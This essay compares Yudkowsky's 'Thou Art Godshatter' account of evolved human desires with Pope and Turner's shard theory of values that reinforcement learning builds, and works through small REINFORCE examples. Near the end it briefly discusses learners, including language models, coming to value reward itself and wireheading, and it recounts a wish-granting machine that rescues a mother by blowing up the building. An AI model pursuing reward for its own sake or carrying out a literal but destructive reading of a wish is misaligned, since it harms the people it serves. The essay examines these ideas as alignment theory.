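# Godshatter and Learned Shards: Evolved Desires Compared with the Values Reinforcement Builds

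## Where the two phrases come from

Two accounts of human motivation use the word "shard" for a desire. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes human desires as what natural selection produced instead of a single wish to spread one's genes. In the shard theory that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, a shard is an influence on decisions that an individual learns from rewarding experiences over a lifetime. When a small child goes after apple juice, the first account addresses why humans find sugar rewarding at all, and the second addresses how this child came to crawl across the kitchen towards a juice pouch.

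A child likes sugar because of what happened to the child's ancestors over a very long time, and this explanation is much the same for every child. The same child seeks out juice pouches because of a year or two of personal experience. A child who had never come across a juice pouch would still like sugar but wouldn't seek out pouches. Yudkowsky's essay mostly explains desires like the one for sugar, while shard theory mostly explains learned ones like pouch-seeking.

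Biologists had terms for this difference long before either account. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished "proximate" from "ultimate" causes, using the example of a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, to which the bird's physiology responds, and a cold air mass that passed over that night. The ultimate causes were evolutionary. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so over many generations selection had favoured birds that left in response to such cues. Two years later Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, made a finer division with four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism triggers it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. Textbooks usually count the first two as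 proximate and the last two as ultimate.

On Tinbergen's scheme the sugar question is about survival value and the pouch question is about development, so an answer to one does not compete with an answer to the other. (There is one place where the two accounts can collide. How much of the child's finished desire did the genes lay down in advance? That is a question about development too, and people who agree on all the evolutionary history still disagree about it.)

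### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals in a population differ, they inherit some of the differences from their parents, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common. This process involves no foresight. If ancestors whose brains rewarded the taste of sugar ate more calories and left more descendants, brains that reward sugar spread, whether or not any ancestor knew why sugar was useful.

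Counting offspring is not quite enough, because an animal can also spread its variants by helping relatives who carry copies of them. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in 1964. His rule states that selection favours a tendency to help when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper in offspring forgone, B is the benefit to the relative in extra offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, since half of three is more than one. If the sister gains only one extra offspring, it does not. Inclusive genetic fitness is the measure that results: how well an organism's heritable variants spread, once its effects on the reproduction of relatives are in the count.

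The r in the rule measures relatedness by the genes that vary within a breeding population. A sister is one-half related to you because any variant in your genome has a 50% chance of being in hers. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns against the easy mistake of reading r as the share of all genes that two organisms have in common. By his figure, chimpanzees share 95% of a human's genes, but that doesn't make raising a chimpanzee good for a human's fitness.

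Yudkowsky also jokes about an "Evolution Fairy" obsessed with fitness, which risks suggesting that evolution has goals. One commenter on the essay objected that inclusive fitness is not, strictly, the goal of anything, because only minds have goals and selection is not a mind. That is right, but Yudkowsky's argument does not require fitness to be a goal. Fitness determines which variants spread whether or not anyone pursues it, and for nearly all of human history nobody had heard of it.

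### Reward and credit assignment

The term "reinforcement learning" covers a family of machine learning methods and related models in psychology and neuroscience. A learner acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the result. It then changes so that it more often does what came before high scores. In an animal, the score comes from brain circuits that respond to events such as sugar on the tongue. In a machine, a programmer writes the scoring rule or trains a second system to do the scoring.

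One of the simplest rules, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, fits on a line:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the learner's adjustable settings, s for the situation, a for the action it took, π(a | s) for the probability of taking that action in that situation, R for the reward that followed, and α for the size of the learning step. The last factor is the direction to move the settings to make the action more probable. So the rule nudges the learner towards repeating that action in that situation, in proportion to the reward.

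Suppose a simulated rat has two levers and a single setting θ that fixes its chance of pressing the left one, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ at zero the chance is 50%. For this learner a press on the left lever changes θ by αR(1 − p). If α and R are both 1, one rewarded press takes the chance to about 62%, a second to 71% and a third to 76%. A press that earns nothing leaves θ where it was. The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier on the change. The rat need not have any idea of reward, let alone want it, for the rule to work. (Whether real brains follow anything like this rule is a further question, and one that the arithmetic cannot settle.)

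In ordinary life, a reward follows a long string of perceptions, thoughts and movements, and credit assignment determines which of them to strengthen. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives a social example. Someone sees a friend smile, and the person's reward centre activates. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts have more influence the next time the friend is nearby. If the credit had gone to the café where they were sitting, the person would have learned to like the café instead.

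### Godshatter, from the novel to the essay

The word "godshatter" comes from Vernor Vinge's 1992 science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes its setting, a galaxy divided into concentric "Zones of Thought" where physics limits how intelligent anything can be. Thought is impossible at the core. Earth lies in the next zone out, the Slow Zone. The outermost zone is the Transcend, where intelligence tends towards the godlike. The characters call the beings who live there Powers.

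Old One, one of the Powers, has rebuilt a human spacefarer named Pham Nuwen to serve as its agent. A hostile intelligence then attacks and kills Old One, which spends its last moments forcing enormous amounts of information into Pham's mind. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Pham describes this to Ravna, a librarian, who recognises it as godshatter, a phenomenon known in the novel's field of "Applied Theology".

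In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire upon the Deep*, godshatter is the fragments of a far greater mind inside a human one. In a passage from chapter 41, reproduced in Zhurnaly's *CountermeasureAndGodshatter* (2004), Vinge writes that "Pham and godshatter and Countermeasure would not survive that submergence", which makes godshatter a thing lodged in Pham and distinct from him. Jo Walton read it the same way in Reactor's *All right, one quest. But never another!* (2011), where Pham is a trader with "pieces of a god in his head". The critic John Clute, in his introduction to the novel (2020), calls Pham a "partial" of the Power housed in a human psyche. Reference works differ a little on whether the word means the event or what the event leaves behind. Minne (2019), in *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, uses it as a verb, writing that Old One "Godshatters" and turns into Pham. That cannot be quite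 right, since Pham is active well before the attack in Minne's own summary.

Other writers have since changed the word's meaning. *Godshatter*, an entry in Orion's Arm's encyclopedia of an invented far future, leaves out the fragments and defines the word as the psychological breakdown of a lesser mind that a greater one has partly occupied or has abandoned.

Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the word a different meaning. His essay "Thou Art Godshatter", published on 13 November 2007, uses it in the title and once more, two sentences from the end. He never defines it or mentions Vinge, so a commenter explained it to people who had not read the novel. Another commenter traced "Thou art" to Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "Thou art God" is a greeting. The god of the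 essay is natural selection, which Yudkowsky calls "the blind idiot god", and the fragments are what people want: sugar, sex, status, their children's company, music.

The essay relies more on its other phrase, "thousand shards of desire", which appears three times. Yudkowsky writes that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", a utility function being a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is. He claims that selection for fitness alone built creatures who want many things but rarely fitness itself.

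Yudkowsky borrows the term loosely and reverses one part of the novel. Old One had a mind and a purpose, and at the climax Pham uses what it left in him to do what Old One would have wanted, by setting off the weapon that destroys the enemy. In Yudkowsky's version, the fragments are desires left by evolution, and they often lead people to do things that don't help them reproduce. People enjoy sweets that do them no good and sex with contraception, and he thinks it's good that they do. He kept Vinge's image of something singular and powerful that ends up in human heads only as pieces.

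### How shard theory got its name

Fifteen years later, another group took up the image. On 14 July 2022 Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. The other two contributors were Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The name was in use by 11 August, when David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) described a research programme on how the "reinforcement schedules" of learning agents (roughly, what they get rewarded for and when) relate to the values they learn. "The shard theory of human values", the post that became the theory's standard statement, followed in September.

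Turner says he suggested the name to Pope when it struck him that human values are influences on decisions that switch on in particular contexts. "Shards of value" seemed the obvious name for them, and he had in mind the shards of desire in Yudkowsky's essay. People have joked several times that he picked the name only because it sounds good, which he denies.

His other reasons come from comparing shards to crystals. A real crystal can look different from one face to another, and a shard of value can have facets that show in different contexts. Crystals grow, and a shard gains influence each time reward follows it. He also expects shards to promote their own growth. For example, someone with a banana-shard eats more bananas, which brings more reward and strengthens the banana-shard. One can partly predict a crystal from its first bit of lattice, and Turner imagines something similar for values.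 A shard is also rigid and incomplete, a piece of some whole. He guesses that the whole is a utility function that a person's shards might eventually settle on after reflection and something like bargaining among themselves.

This last reason reverses the order in the 2007 essay. Yudkowsky's shards are what was left when the single criterion of fitness splintered, whereas Turner's shards come first, grow, and form a whole only late, if ever. The point about growth also doesn't apply to evolved desires, because selection changes which genes are common in a population over generations, and one person eating bananas doesn't speed that up.

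Turner took a name from Yudkowsky, but the mechanism came from elsewhere. When Pope appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, an essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the learning of associations that psychologists have studied in animals for over a century. Yudkowsky's essay does mention reinforcement learning. He thinks that selection built brains with reward signals, and that animals then learn which prey taste best. But he was explaining where the rewards came from, and Pope and Turner took up the question of how learning turns them into one person's particular wants.

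Because "shard" now has both meanings, separate terms are useful. The older sense is an *evolved drive*, a motivation whose form is largely set by genes that selection favoured. The newer sense is a *learned shard*, a set of computations that similar past rewards have built and that particular contexts activate. The child's pleasure in sweetness is a good candidate for an evolved drive, and the pull of the foil pouch is a learned shard. Many desires, including the fear of death, are much harder to classify.

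## Godshatter: human desires as products of natural selection

Genes spread only through reproduction, and human brains are clever enough to work out what leads to it. Yudkowsky begins *Thou Art Godshatter* by asking why people nevertheless enjoy sex that can't produce a child, and why they invented the condom. He answers that brains learned from rewards long before they could plan, and that the rewards stayed in place when planning evolved.

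### The argument step by step

He starts by claiming that selection has a single criterion, inclusive fitness. Strength, intelligence and even survival matter only if they affect it. An animal with steel skin would lose out to its soft-skinned neighbours if growing the steel left it with 1% fewer offspring.

This is slightly oversimplified. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides developed much of the evolutionary psychology that Yudkowsky relies on. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out that sexual reproduction divides a genome into sets of genes that reach the next generation by different routes. Genes in the mitochondria, for example, pass only from mothers to children, so a variant there can spread even if it is bad for sons. Strictly speaking, an individual therefore has no single fitness. But each set of genes still spreads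 according to how well it gets copied, so the correction weakens Yudkowsky's argument only slightly.

He claims that an animal could, in principle, pursue fitness directly. He calls such an animal a consequentialist, meaning only that it picks actions by predicting their results, not that it holds the moral theory of that name. People sometimes object that it would starve without a separate urge to eat, but he replies that it would eat because it would know that starving animals don't reproduce. It would investigate its surroundings for the same kind of reason, without needing to feel curious. It would give up sweets as soon as they became bad for it. A grandmother of this species would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

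An animal that deliberately pursued fitness would need to know what leads to reproductive success. Biologists have understood the main causes for a century at most, so Yudkowsky supposes that the genes would have to supply this knowledge as a stock of explicit strategies. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. If they are right, it is unsurprising that humans don't pursue fitness, and the argument gets shorter, because Yudkowsky needs the premise that such an animal is possible only to show that there is something to explain.

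He thinks selection rules this animal out in practice because it cannot redesign a whole brain at once. Programmers who "refactor" a program, reorganising its structure without changing what it does, can leave it broken for a week while they work, but a lineage of animals has to reproduce in every generation. A new variant generally spreads only if it does well alongside the genes that are already there, and an animal whose hunger had been partly replaced by an incomplete theory of nutrition would probably starve. This process can produce arrangements an engineer wouldn't have chosen, such as the vertebrate retina, where the nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light.

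Yudkowsky allows that another billion years of selection might produce real fitness maximizers. He mentions the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye* as an example. A commenter on *Thou Art Godshatter* objected that those aliens reproduce because their biology forces them to, whatever they think about it.

For millions of years before any animal could plan, animals learned by reinforcement. An animal might eat sugary fruit in autumn, store the calories as fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. If its only reward came with the birth, that reward would arrive most of a year after the fruit, and its brain would have to assign credit to that one meal among everything the animal had done since. A sweet taste arrives almost at once, so animals whose brains rewarded sweetness had a signal they could learn from, and on average they left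 more young. In Yudkowsky's terms, the reward for sweetness correlates with fitness at long distance and with behaviour at short distance.

Human ancestors later became able to plan by reasoning about distant consequences in many areas of life. They already had rewards that worked well, and they used their new abilities to get more of what already felt good. Yudkowsky calls this "a relatively simple hack" compared with building a fitness maximizer from scratch. It also explains why humans invented condoms, because a planner who wants sex and has no particular interest in fitness will invent them sooner or later.

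Reward learning is certainly older than human planning, since both insects and mammals do it. The account of how planning came to serve the old rewards is more speculative. The only evidence Yudkowsky offers for this step is that people plan for food, sex and status.

### The step that summaries leave out

Retellings of this argument often leave out reinforcement learning and go straight from selection to desires. *Adaptation Executors*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki, explains that taste buds suit a past in which calories were scarce, but doesn't mention that the eater learns from tasting. In *[SEQ RERUN] Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, MinibearRex (2011) reposted a summary of a companion essay by Yudkowsky. The summary contrasts evolution, which works through actual consequences, with brains, which can imagine consequences. The post mentions reinforcement only in its title.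 *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closer to including learning. It says that evolution gave the writer hunger, and that he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

In the essay, genes supply rewards and leave the rest to learning. An account that omits this middle step makes it look as if genes install each desire in finished form. Yudkowsky (2007) is more explicit in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, where he describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry and says it makes its owner want foods similar to the one it has just eaten. Two animals with identical genes could therefore come to hunt different prey if they grew up in different valleys.

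Yudkowsky doesn't explain how a signal that trains an animal becomes something the animal aims at. He writes that early planners reasoned about how to get "the existing reinforcers", which could mean apples or the pleasant taste of apples. The simulated rat learned to press a lever without wanting reward, and an animal might likewise learn to plan for apples without ever planning for pleasure.

### Executing adaptations

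The idea that organisms don't pursue fitness predates Yudkowsky's 2007 godshatter essay. It came from a school of evolutionary psychology that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Tooby and Cosmides joined the anthropologist Donald Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Two days before the godshatter essay, Yudkowsky opened another post with a line from Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 chapter: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers" rather than as fitness-maximizers.

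An adaptation is a feature that exists because it solved a problem for an organism's ancestors and so helped them or their relatives reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when the feature responds to its usual triggers. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, a woman salting her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness maximizers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Selection acted on Susan's ancestors and can't adjust her behaviour in the present.

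Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, disagreed with colleagues who studied whether people's behaviour today increases the number of their descendants. He thought this was usually the wrong thing to measure, because calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, which a count of today's children can't settle. Fever may well be an adaptation against infection, yet people with the highest fevers might have fewer children than people who never fell ill. By the same reasoning, the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now.

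Symons's most vivid example is the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. In 1985 a researcher named Bailey reported that he had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that would last 12 hours. Among the men, smokers tended to be poorer, and richer men were more likely to find wives. Symons saw no reason to expect that smoking had a hidden reproductive benefit. He thought it more useful to study what the drugs do to the brain, since that would reveal something about the circuits they act on.

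### Sugar and contraception

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when some feature of the environment that an adaptation depends on moves outside the range in which the adaptation evolved. Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment separately for each adaptation, as a statistical composite of the conditions that affected how well that adaptation worked. They warn against picturing it as a single place, such as the African savannah. The present can therefore be new for an adaptation that evolved when sugar was scarce, but ordinary for one that depends on gravity, which has not changed.

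Human taste evolved when calories were scarce and there was no confectionery. Yudkowsky imagines a line of ancestors who each liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, until the liking became universal 2,763 generations later. He thinks the same liking can have the opposite result in a rich country today, where someone who wants chocolate might plan how to get it, eat it, get fat, get fewer dates and have fewer children. He gives no figures for the last few steps, and they are the weakest part of the story. But the argument requires only that people still like sugar when eating more of it no longer helps them reproduce.

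*Adaptation Executors* suggests that if taste buds tracked fitness itself, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, which doesn't seem to happen. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay said they could tell when they were short of protein or fat, though one of them admitted that rich food still tasted good when he had eaten too much of it. Another replied, citing a review of rat experiments, that animals, especially omnivores, often fail to choose the best diet available to them. Cosmides, in a line quoted in *The Evolution of Human Behavior*, called a fast-food restaurant "a little monument to the diet of our ancient ancestors". Symons suspected that fast food might reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer cooking does.

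Contraception breaks the chain at a different point. Sweetness still usually means calories, but extra calories have stopped helping, whereas sex itself has stopped leading reliably to children. Before contraception, it did so often enough that a brain could reward sex without checking whether conception was possible. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, another of his 2007 essays, Yudkowsky describes a man and a woman who meet in a bar. The man likes her clear complexion, which comes from makeup. She likes his confident manner, which in an ancestral group would have suggested that he could provide for children. They go to a hotel, use a condom and part. Every part of their attraction evolved through its effects on reproduction, but neither of them wants a child.

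One commenter on the godshatter essay thought that people would have evolved a disgust for condoms if sex had been rare enough, for example if men and women had met on a beach only once a year. Another replied that our ancestors would also have needed to have contraception. The reply is right, since an aversion to condoms couldn't have helped anyone leave more children before condoms existed. But the first commenter's point may hold for the future. If people who dislike contraception have more children, and the dislike is partly heritable, it will spread.

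A better objection is that many people do want children, and some go to sperm banks to have them. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he lists the love of sons and daughters among human desires. But wanting a child is very different from wanting fitness. A man who wanted fitness would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, and very few men do.

Mismatch can also suppress a desire where it would do no harm. Tooby and Cosmides discuss unrelated children in Israeli kibbutzim who grew up together in small groups from infancy and later had no sexual interest in one another. They propose that the brain judges who is a relative partly by who was around in the first few years of life, which was a good guess for most of human history. No obvious reward trains this indifference, so it is hard to explain on Yudkowsky's account, in which genes mostly supply rewards and learning builds desires from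 them.

### What counts as a shard of desire

Yudkowsky never defines a "shard of desire", and one can read the phrase in at least three ways.

A shard could mean an evolved reward signal. Shortly before Yudkowsky first uses the phrase, he lists rewards that organisms evolved, such as those for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and discovering important truths. He then attributes the splintering partly to early brains, which "could only utilize short-term desires". On this reading, shards are part of the system that trains a person, and nearly everyone has the same ones.

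Other passages suggest an evolved taste, a broad liking that a person feels and can act on. Yudkowsky writes of "a thousand delicious tastes, matched to ancient reinforcers", and a taste matched to a reinforcer is presumably not the reinforcer itself. Near the end of the essay he adds tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge.

Right after the delicious tastes, Yudkowsky lists sex with birth control, chocolate, and the music of Bach on a CD. If these are shards, then a shard can be a whole adult desire. But selection alone can't explain a love of Bach, which also depends a good deal on learning. Bach died in 1750, too recently for a gene to have become universal by making people love his music. Someone who loves it may have an evolved liking for pattern, but probably also grew up around a piano or a church choir.

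Most of the text makes sense if a shard is an evolved taste. People then seek chocolate and Bach because they have such tastes, which is also the most natural way to read the sentence about chocolate and Bach. This reading matches the meaning of the term "evolved drive."

How much Yudkowsky is claiming depends on what he means by shards. If they are whole adult desires, selection did not produce all of them. If they are rewards or broad tastes, his claim requires that genes can build them. That is easy to believe for sweetness, which has its own receptors on the tongue, but much harder for the discovery of important truths, since nothing in the body detects importance the way the tongue detects sugar.

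### The argument without a goal

The image of a god in pieces invites the objection that selection has no purposes, so there was never anything to break.

Tooby and Cosmides had made a similar complaint about evolutionary writing in general seventeen years before the essay. People find it natural to talk in terms of purposes, they wrote, and even physicists will say that a muon "wants to decay". This is harmless until someone takes it literally, which is easy to do with behaviour because brains do contain goals. People mistakenly infer from the fact that selection favours fitness that animals strive for it. Yudkowsky agrees. His *Evolutionary Psychology* describes evolution as a statistical regularity in the reproductive history of ancestors, and says firmly that nobody who gets angry is subconsciously trying to have children. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson had written much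 the same in 1988, in a passage that *Response to Buller* reproduces. They said that no one imagines fitness is an overriding goal "in any direct sense".

His argument doesn't need the image, and one can restate it without any goals except those of people and other animals:

1. In past environments, some heritable variants led to more descendants than their rivals did, and these variants became common.
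2. Some of them built brains with rewards for sweetness, sex, company and other things that, on average, went along with having more descendants.
3. No variants that made fitness itself an animal's goal became common. A brain of that kind would have needed a great many coordinated changes, and reward learning already worked.
4. Later variants gave human ancestors the ability to plan, and they planned for the things that they already liked.
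5. People today inherit these brains, so they seek sugar and sex even where neither leads to more descendants.

Humans have many desires because their ancestors faced many different problems, and a reward that helped with one was often no use for another. No ancestor ever had a single desire for fitness that later broke into many. This restatement of Yudkowsky's idea loses only the suggestion that something went wrong. He writes that evolution's focus on fitness "was not faithfully transmitted", as if human beings were a bad copy of something.

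### From many desires to complex values

Yudkowsky revealed a further purpose only in the comments. Stuart Armstrong, a reader, suggested that the essay would explain why formal moral systems are either hideously complicated or leave out important parts of morality, because people have far more urges and needs than they realise. Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding the "hidden subtext", and added that even the hideously complicated systems don't capture a fraction of morality.

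Over the following weeks he built on this in other posts that link back to the essay. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* argues that people value things besides happiness, such as making a real scientific discovery rather than taking a pill that feels like making one. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. He concludes that no short description of a wish is safe, because the person making it also cares about so many other things.

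Our evolutionary history gives good reason to expect several basic drives, and it makes fitness a very poor candidate for the single thing that people really want, but it doesn't rule out every other candidate. Someone could accept all five steps above and still hold that people want only pleasure, and that sugar, sex and Bach are different ways of getting it. Yudkowsky answers that view with the pill, which appeals to what people would choose and doesn't depend on natural selection. He also uses "a thousand" as a figure of speech and never tries to count.

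One commenter accepted that humans have many desires but thought this was a defect. He pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue also had "many desires", such as a rule that a knight is worth three pawns. These rules were rough guides to winning, and a better machine would need fewer of them. He thought that human drives are likewise rough guides to having grandchildren, and that a properly working brain would reconstruct the original goal.

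The comparison fails because Deep Blue's engineers wanted it to win. If they saw that one of its rules lost games, they could remove it. Nobody wanted human beings to maximize their fitness, so a love of music isn't a mistake even if it does nothing for fitness. Yudkowsky told another commenter that a future without art, fun or love would horrify him even if the people living in it didn't mind. He was judging that future by his own values, and he saw no reason to give them up because natural selection produced them.

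The inference that human values are complex also depends on how many of them the genes supplied. Yudkowsky writes as though a separate evolved taste lay behind most of what people care about. But a few evolved rewards could also produce very complicated values if each person's experience attached those rewards to different things.

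## Shards: influences on decisions built by reinforcement during a life

Pope and Turner think that most human values arise from fairly crude evolved rewards and a great deal of experience. Their September 2022 post describes how a baby might come to like apple juice this way.

### What a shard is

"The Shard Theory of Human Values" uses "value" broadly, for any context-dependent influence on a person's decisions. Someone who reaches for a donut whenever one is nearby values donuts in this sense, although few people would list donuts among their values. One reader pointed out that philosophers would call this a desire.

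"The shard theory of human values" defines a shard as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". The context is the activity in a person's brain, and the person's surroundings matter only through their effects on that activity. Since a circuit fires because of signals from other circuits, thinking about a juice pouch could activate a juice shard even when there is no pouch in the room.

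The parts of a shard, which Pope and Turner call subshards, can favour different plans. Someone's family shard might include one subshard that favours plans in which the whole family is happy, and another that favours plans in which their mother is proud of them. Some subshards are simple reflexes, while others use predictions about what an action will lead to. None of them is a separate mind with its own beliefs, and Pope and Turner guess that most shards pursue goals only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

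People can also have a shard they would rather not have. Many people who are afraid of spiders want to lose the fear, because their other shards influence how they think about their future. On this theory it is ordinary to want some of one's values to change, whereas a person with a single fixed utility function would have no reason to want it changed.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The theory begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and planning. Pope and Turner assume its local wiring starts out largely random. Genes determine the large-scale layout, such as where the optic nerve leads, but mostly not the individual connections within a region. When experimenters rerouted the nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, something like a visual cortex seemed to grow there. This suggests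 that a patch of cortex learns its job from its inputs, though it is evidence about perception, not desires.

Pope was more careful on AXRP, where he said that genes do specify the cortex's structure at birth, but that the specification contains little information about behaviour. He also accepted that genes specify some brain circuits exactly. Turner infers from the random wiring that the genome cannot attach a desire directly to a concept the brain has not yet learned. This claim is called information inaccessibility.

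They also assume that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, such as whether an edge will appear at some point in the visual field or whether the approaching figure will turn out to be Bill. It then corrects itself against what it actually senses and thinks, so nobody has to label the right answers. Over time this produces a world model, an internal model of the person's surroundings and the effects of their actions. Pope told AXRP that most cognition comes from prediction, in both people and language models, and that a little reinforcement directs it in useful ways.

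The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genes build reward circuitry in the brainstem and midbrain, and when this circuitry issues a reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts and routines that led to it. Pope and Turner don't commit to a particular learning rule.

They call all three assumptions fairly mainstream. The assumption about the cortex has drawn the most criticism, and they hold a strong version that also covers the cerebellum.

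### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner call the juice story speculation and leave out the hedges to keep it short. In the story, genes build a circuit that monitors the taste buds and the body's need for food, and issues a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. A baby picks up a pouch of apple juice, sips some and gets the reward. Her brain strengthens whatever led to the sip, so she becomes more likely to do the same the next time a pouch is in front of her.

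At this stage she has only a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch in the middle of her view. She can't do anything about a pouch behind her, because nothing in her brain represents it.

Meanwhile, she is building a rough world model through prediction. One day this model includes a pouch behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees the pouch, the old reflex fires, and she grabs it and drinks. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so she is more likely to turn the next time she believes there is juice behind her. Her behaviour now depends on where she thinks the juice is, as well as on seeing it.

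Planning develops in much the same way. Her brain has already had to learn what her movements do in order to predict what she will see next. Some computations use those predictions to select movements that will bring a pouch into view. These computations lead to sugar more often than blind reflexes do, so reward strengthens them too.

By now she also has shards for other things, such as friendly adults. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult, she would get neither, so she learns to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe a shard's influence on plans as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that her world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps less likely to carry out others.

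Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes something very similar in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Regions of the lamprey's pallium, the structure that evolved into the cortex in other animals, send signals of varying strength to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. This is good evidence that brains can choose between actions by something like bidding, but not that reward creates the bidders. One of the regions handles fleeing from predators, and a lamprey that had to learn this by trial and error probably wouldn't live long.

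Pope thinks that values also affect which plans a person considers, which would mean that much of what people value shows in the plans they never think of. On AXRP he used the example of a burning building from Yudkowsky's essay on wishes. People who wonder how to get someone's mother out will think first of firefighters rescuing her. They probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body out of the building, unless they are deliberately looking for ways a wish could go wrong.

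### Why the shard steers towards juice

In "Reward is not the optimization target", one of the essays in the series by Pope and colleagues, Turner argues against expecting the baby to end up wanting the reward just because sugar reward built the juice shard. Textbooks encourage that expectation when they define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal.

He argues that credit assignment works on the computations that led to the reward. When the baby reached for the pouch, her brain was processing a pouch, an arm and a direction. The reward therefore strengthened computations about juice, because her brain was not running any about reward, such as "this will activate my sugar-reward circuit, so do it".

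A small extension of the simulated rat from earlier makes this exact. Give a learner two settings, *a* for how much the thought of juice moves it to act and *b* for how much the thought of reward does. Its chance of acting is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(aJ + bW)),

where J is 1 if it has juice in mind and 0 if not, and W is 1 if it has reward in mind and 0 if not. Under the REINFORCE rule, a rewarded action changes *a* by αR(1 − p)J and *b* by αR(1 − p)W. If the learner did not have reward in mind, W is zero and *b* stays where it was, however large the reward.

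If both settings start at zero and α and R equal 1, then after three rewarded reaches with only juice in mind, *a* is about 1.17 and *b* is still zero. If the learner is then offered a wire that delivers reward but no juice, its chance of accepting is 50%, the same as before training, because the rewards for drinking juice have only given it a tendency to go after juice.

Stimulating one's own reward circuits in this way is called wireheading, and Pope and Turner think a grown person would refuse it, not just be indifferent to it. The juice shard favors plans that the person expects to lead to more juice. People who spent their days wireheading would drink less juice, so the shard weighs against wireheading. The same reasoning applies to a pill that would make someone 10% more comfortable with murder. The person's present shards influence the decision, and they weigh against a future with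 more murder.

Pope and Turner sum this up, echoing Tooby and Cosmides's line about adaptation-executers: "Humans are not reward-maximizers, they are value shard-executors." Selection built Susan's taste for salt, and the taste now operates whether or not it helps her reproduce. Likewise, reward built the juice shard, which now influences decisions whether or not they lead to reward.

Turner's view seems to conflict with proofs that some reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in real life. If those conditions held for people, and the most rewarding drug in the world were on another continent, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. To find every reward, a learner would have to try every action at least once, which would soon kill it in the real world.

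### When the thought of reward comes first

The argument fails if the learner has both juice and reward in mind each time it reaches. By the same arithmetic, after three rewarded reaches, *a* and *b* are both about 0.95, and the chance that it accepts the wire has risen to 72%.

Turner accepts that reinforcement can lead a person to value reward itself. He imagines someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. Credit assignment strengthens that thought, and if this keeps happening, the person will come to care more about reward for its own sake, which eventually leads towards wireheading. He adds that the person was probably also thinking about the pizza and the way to the shop, so some of the credit goes to those thoughts.

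What a learner comes to value therefore depends a good deal on which thoughts it has first. Turner thinks people come to care about their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, so by the time they can consider wireheading, they already have shards that count against it. He no longer relies on this argument for language models, which have usually read about reward before anyone trains them with it.

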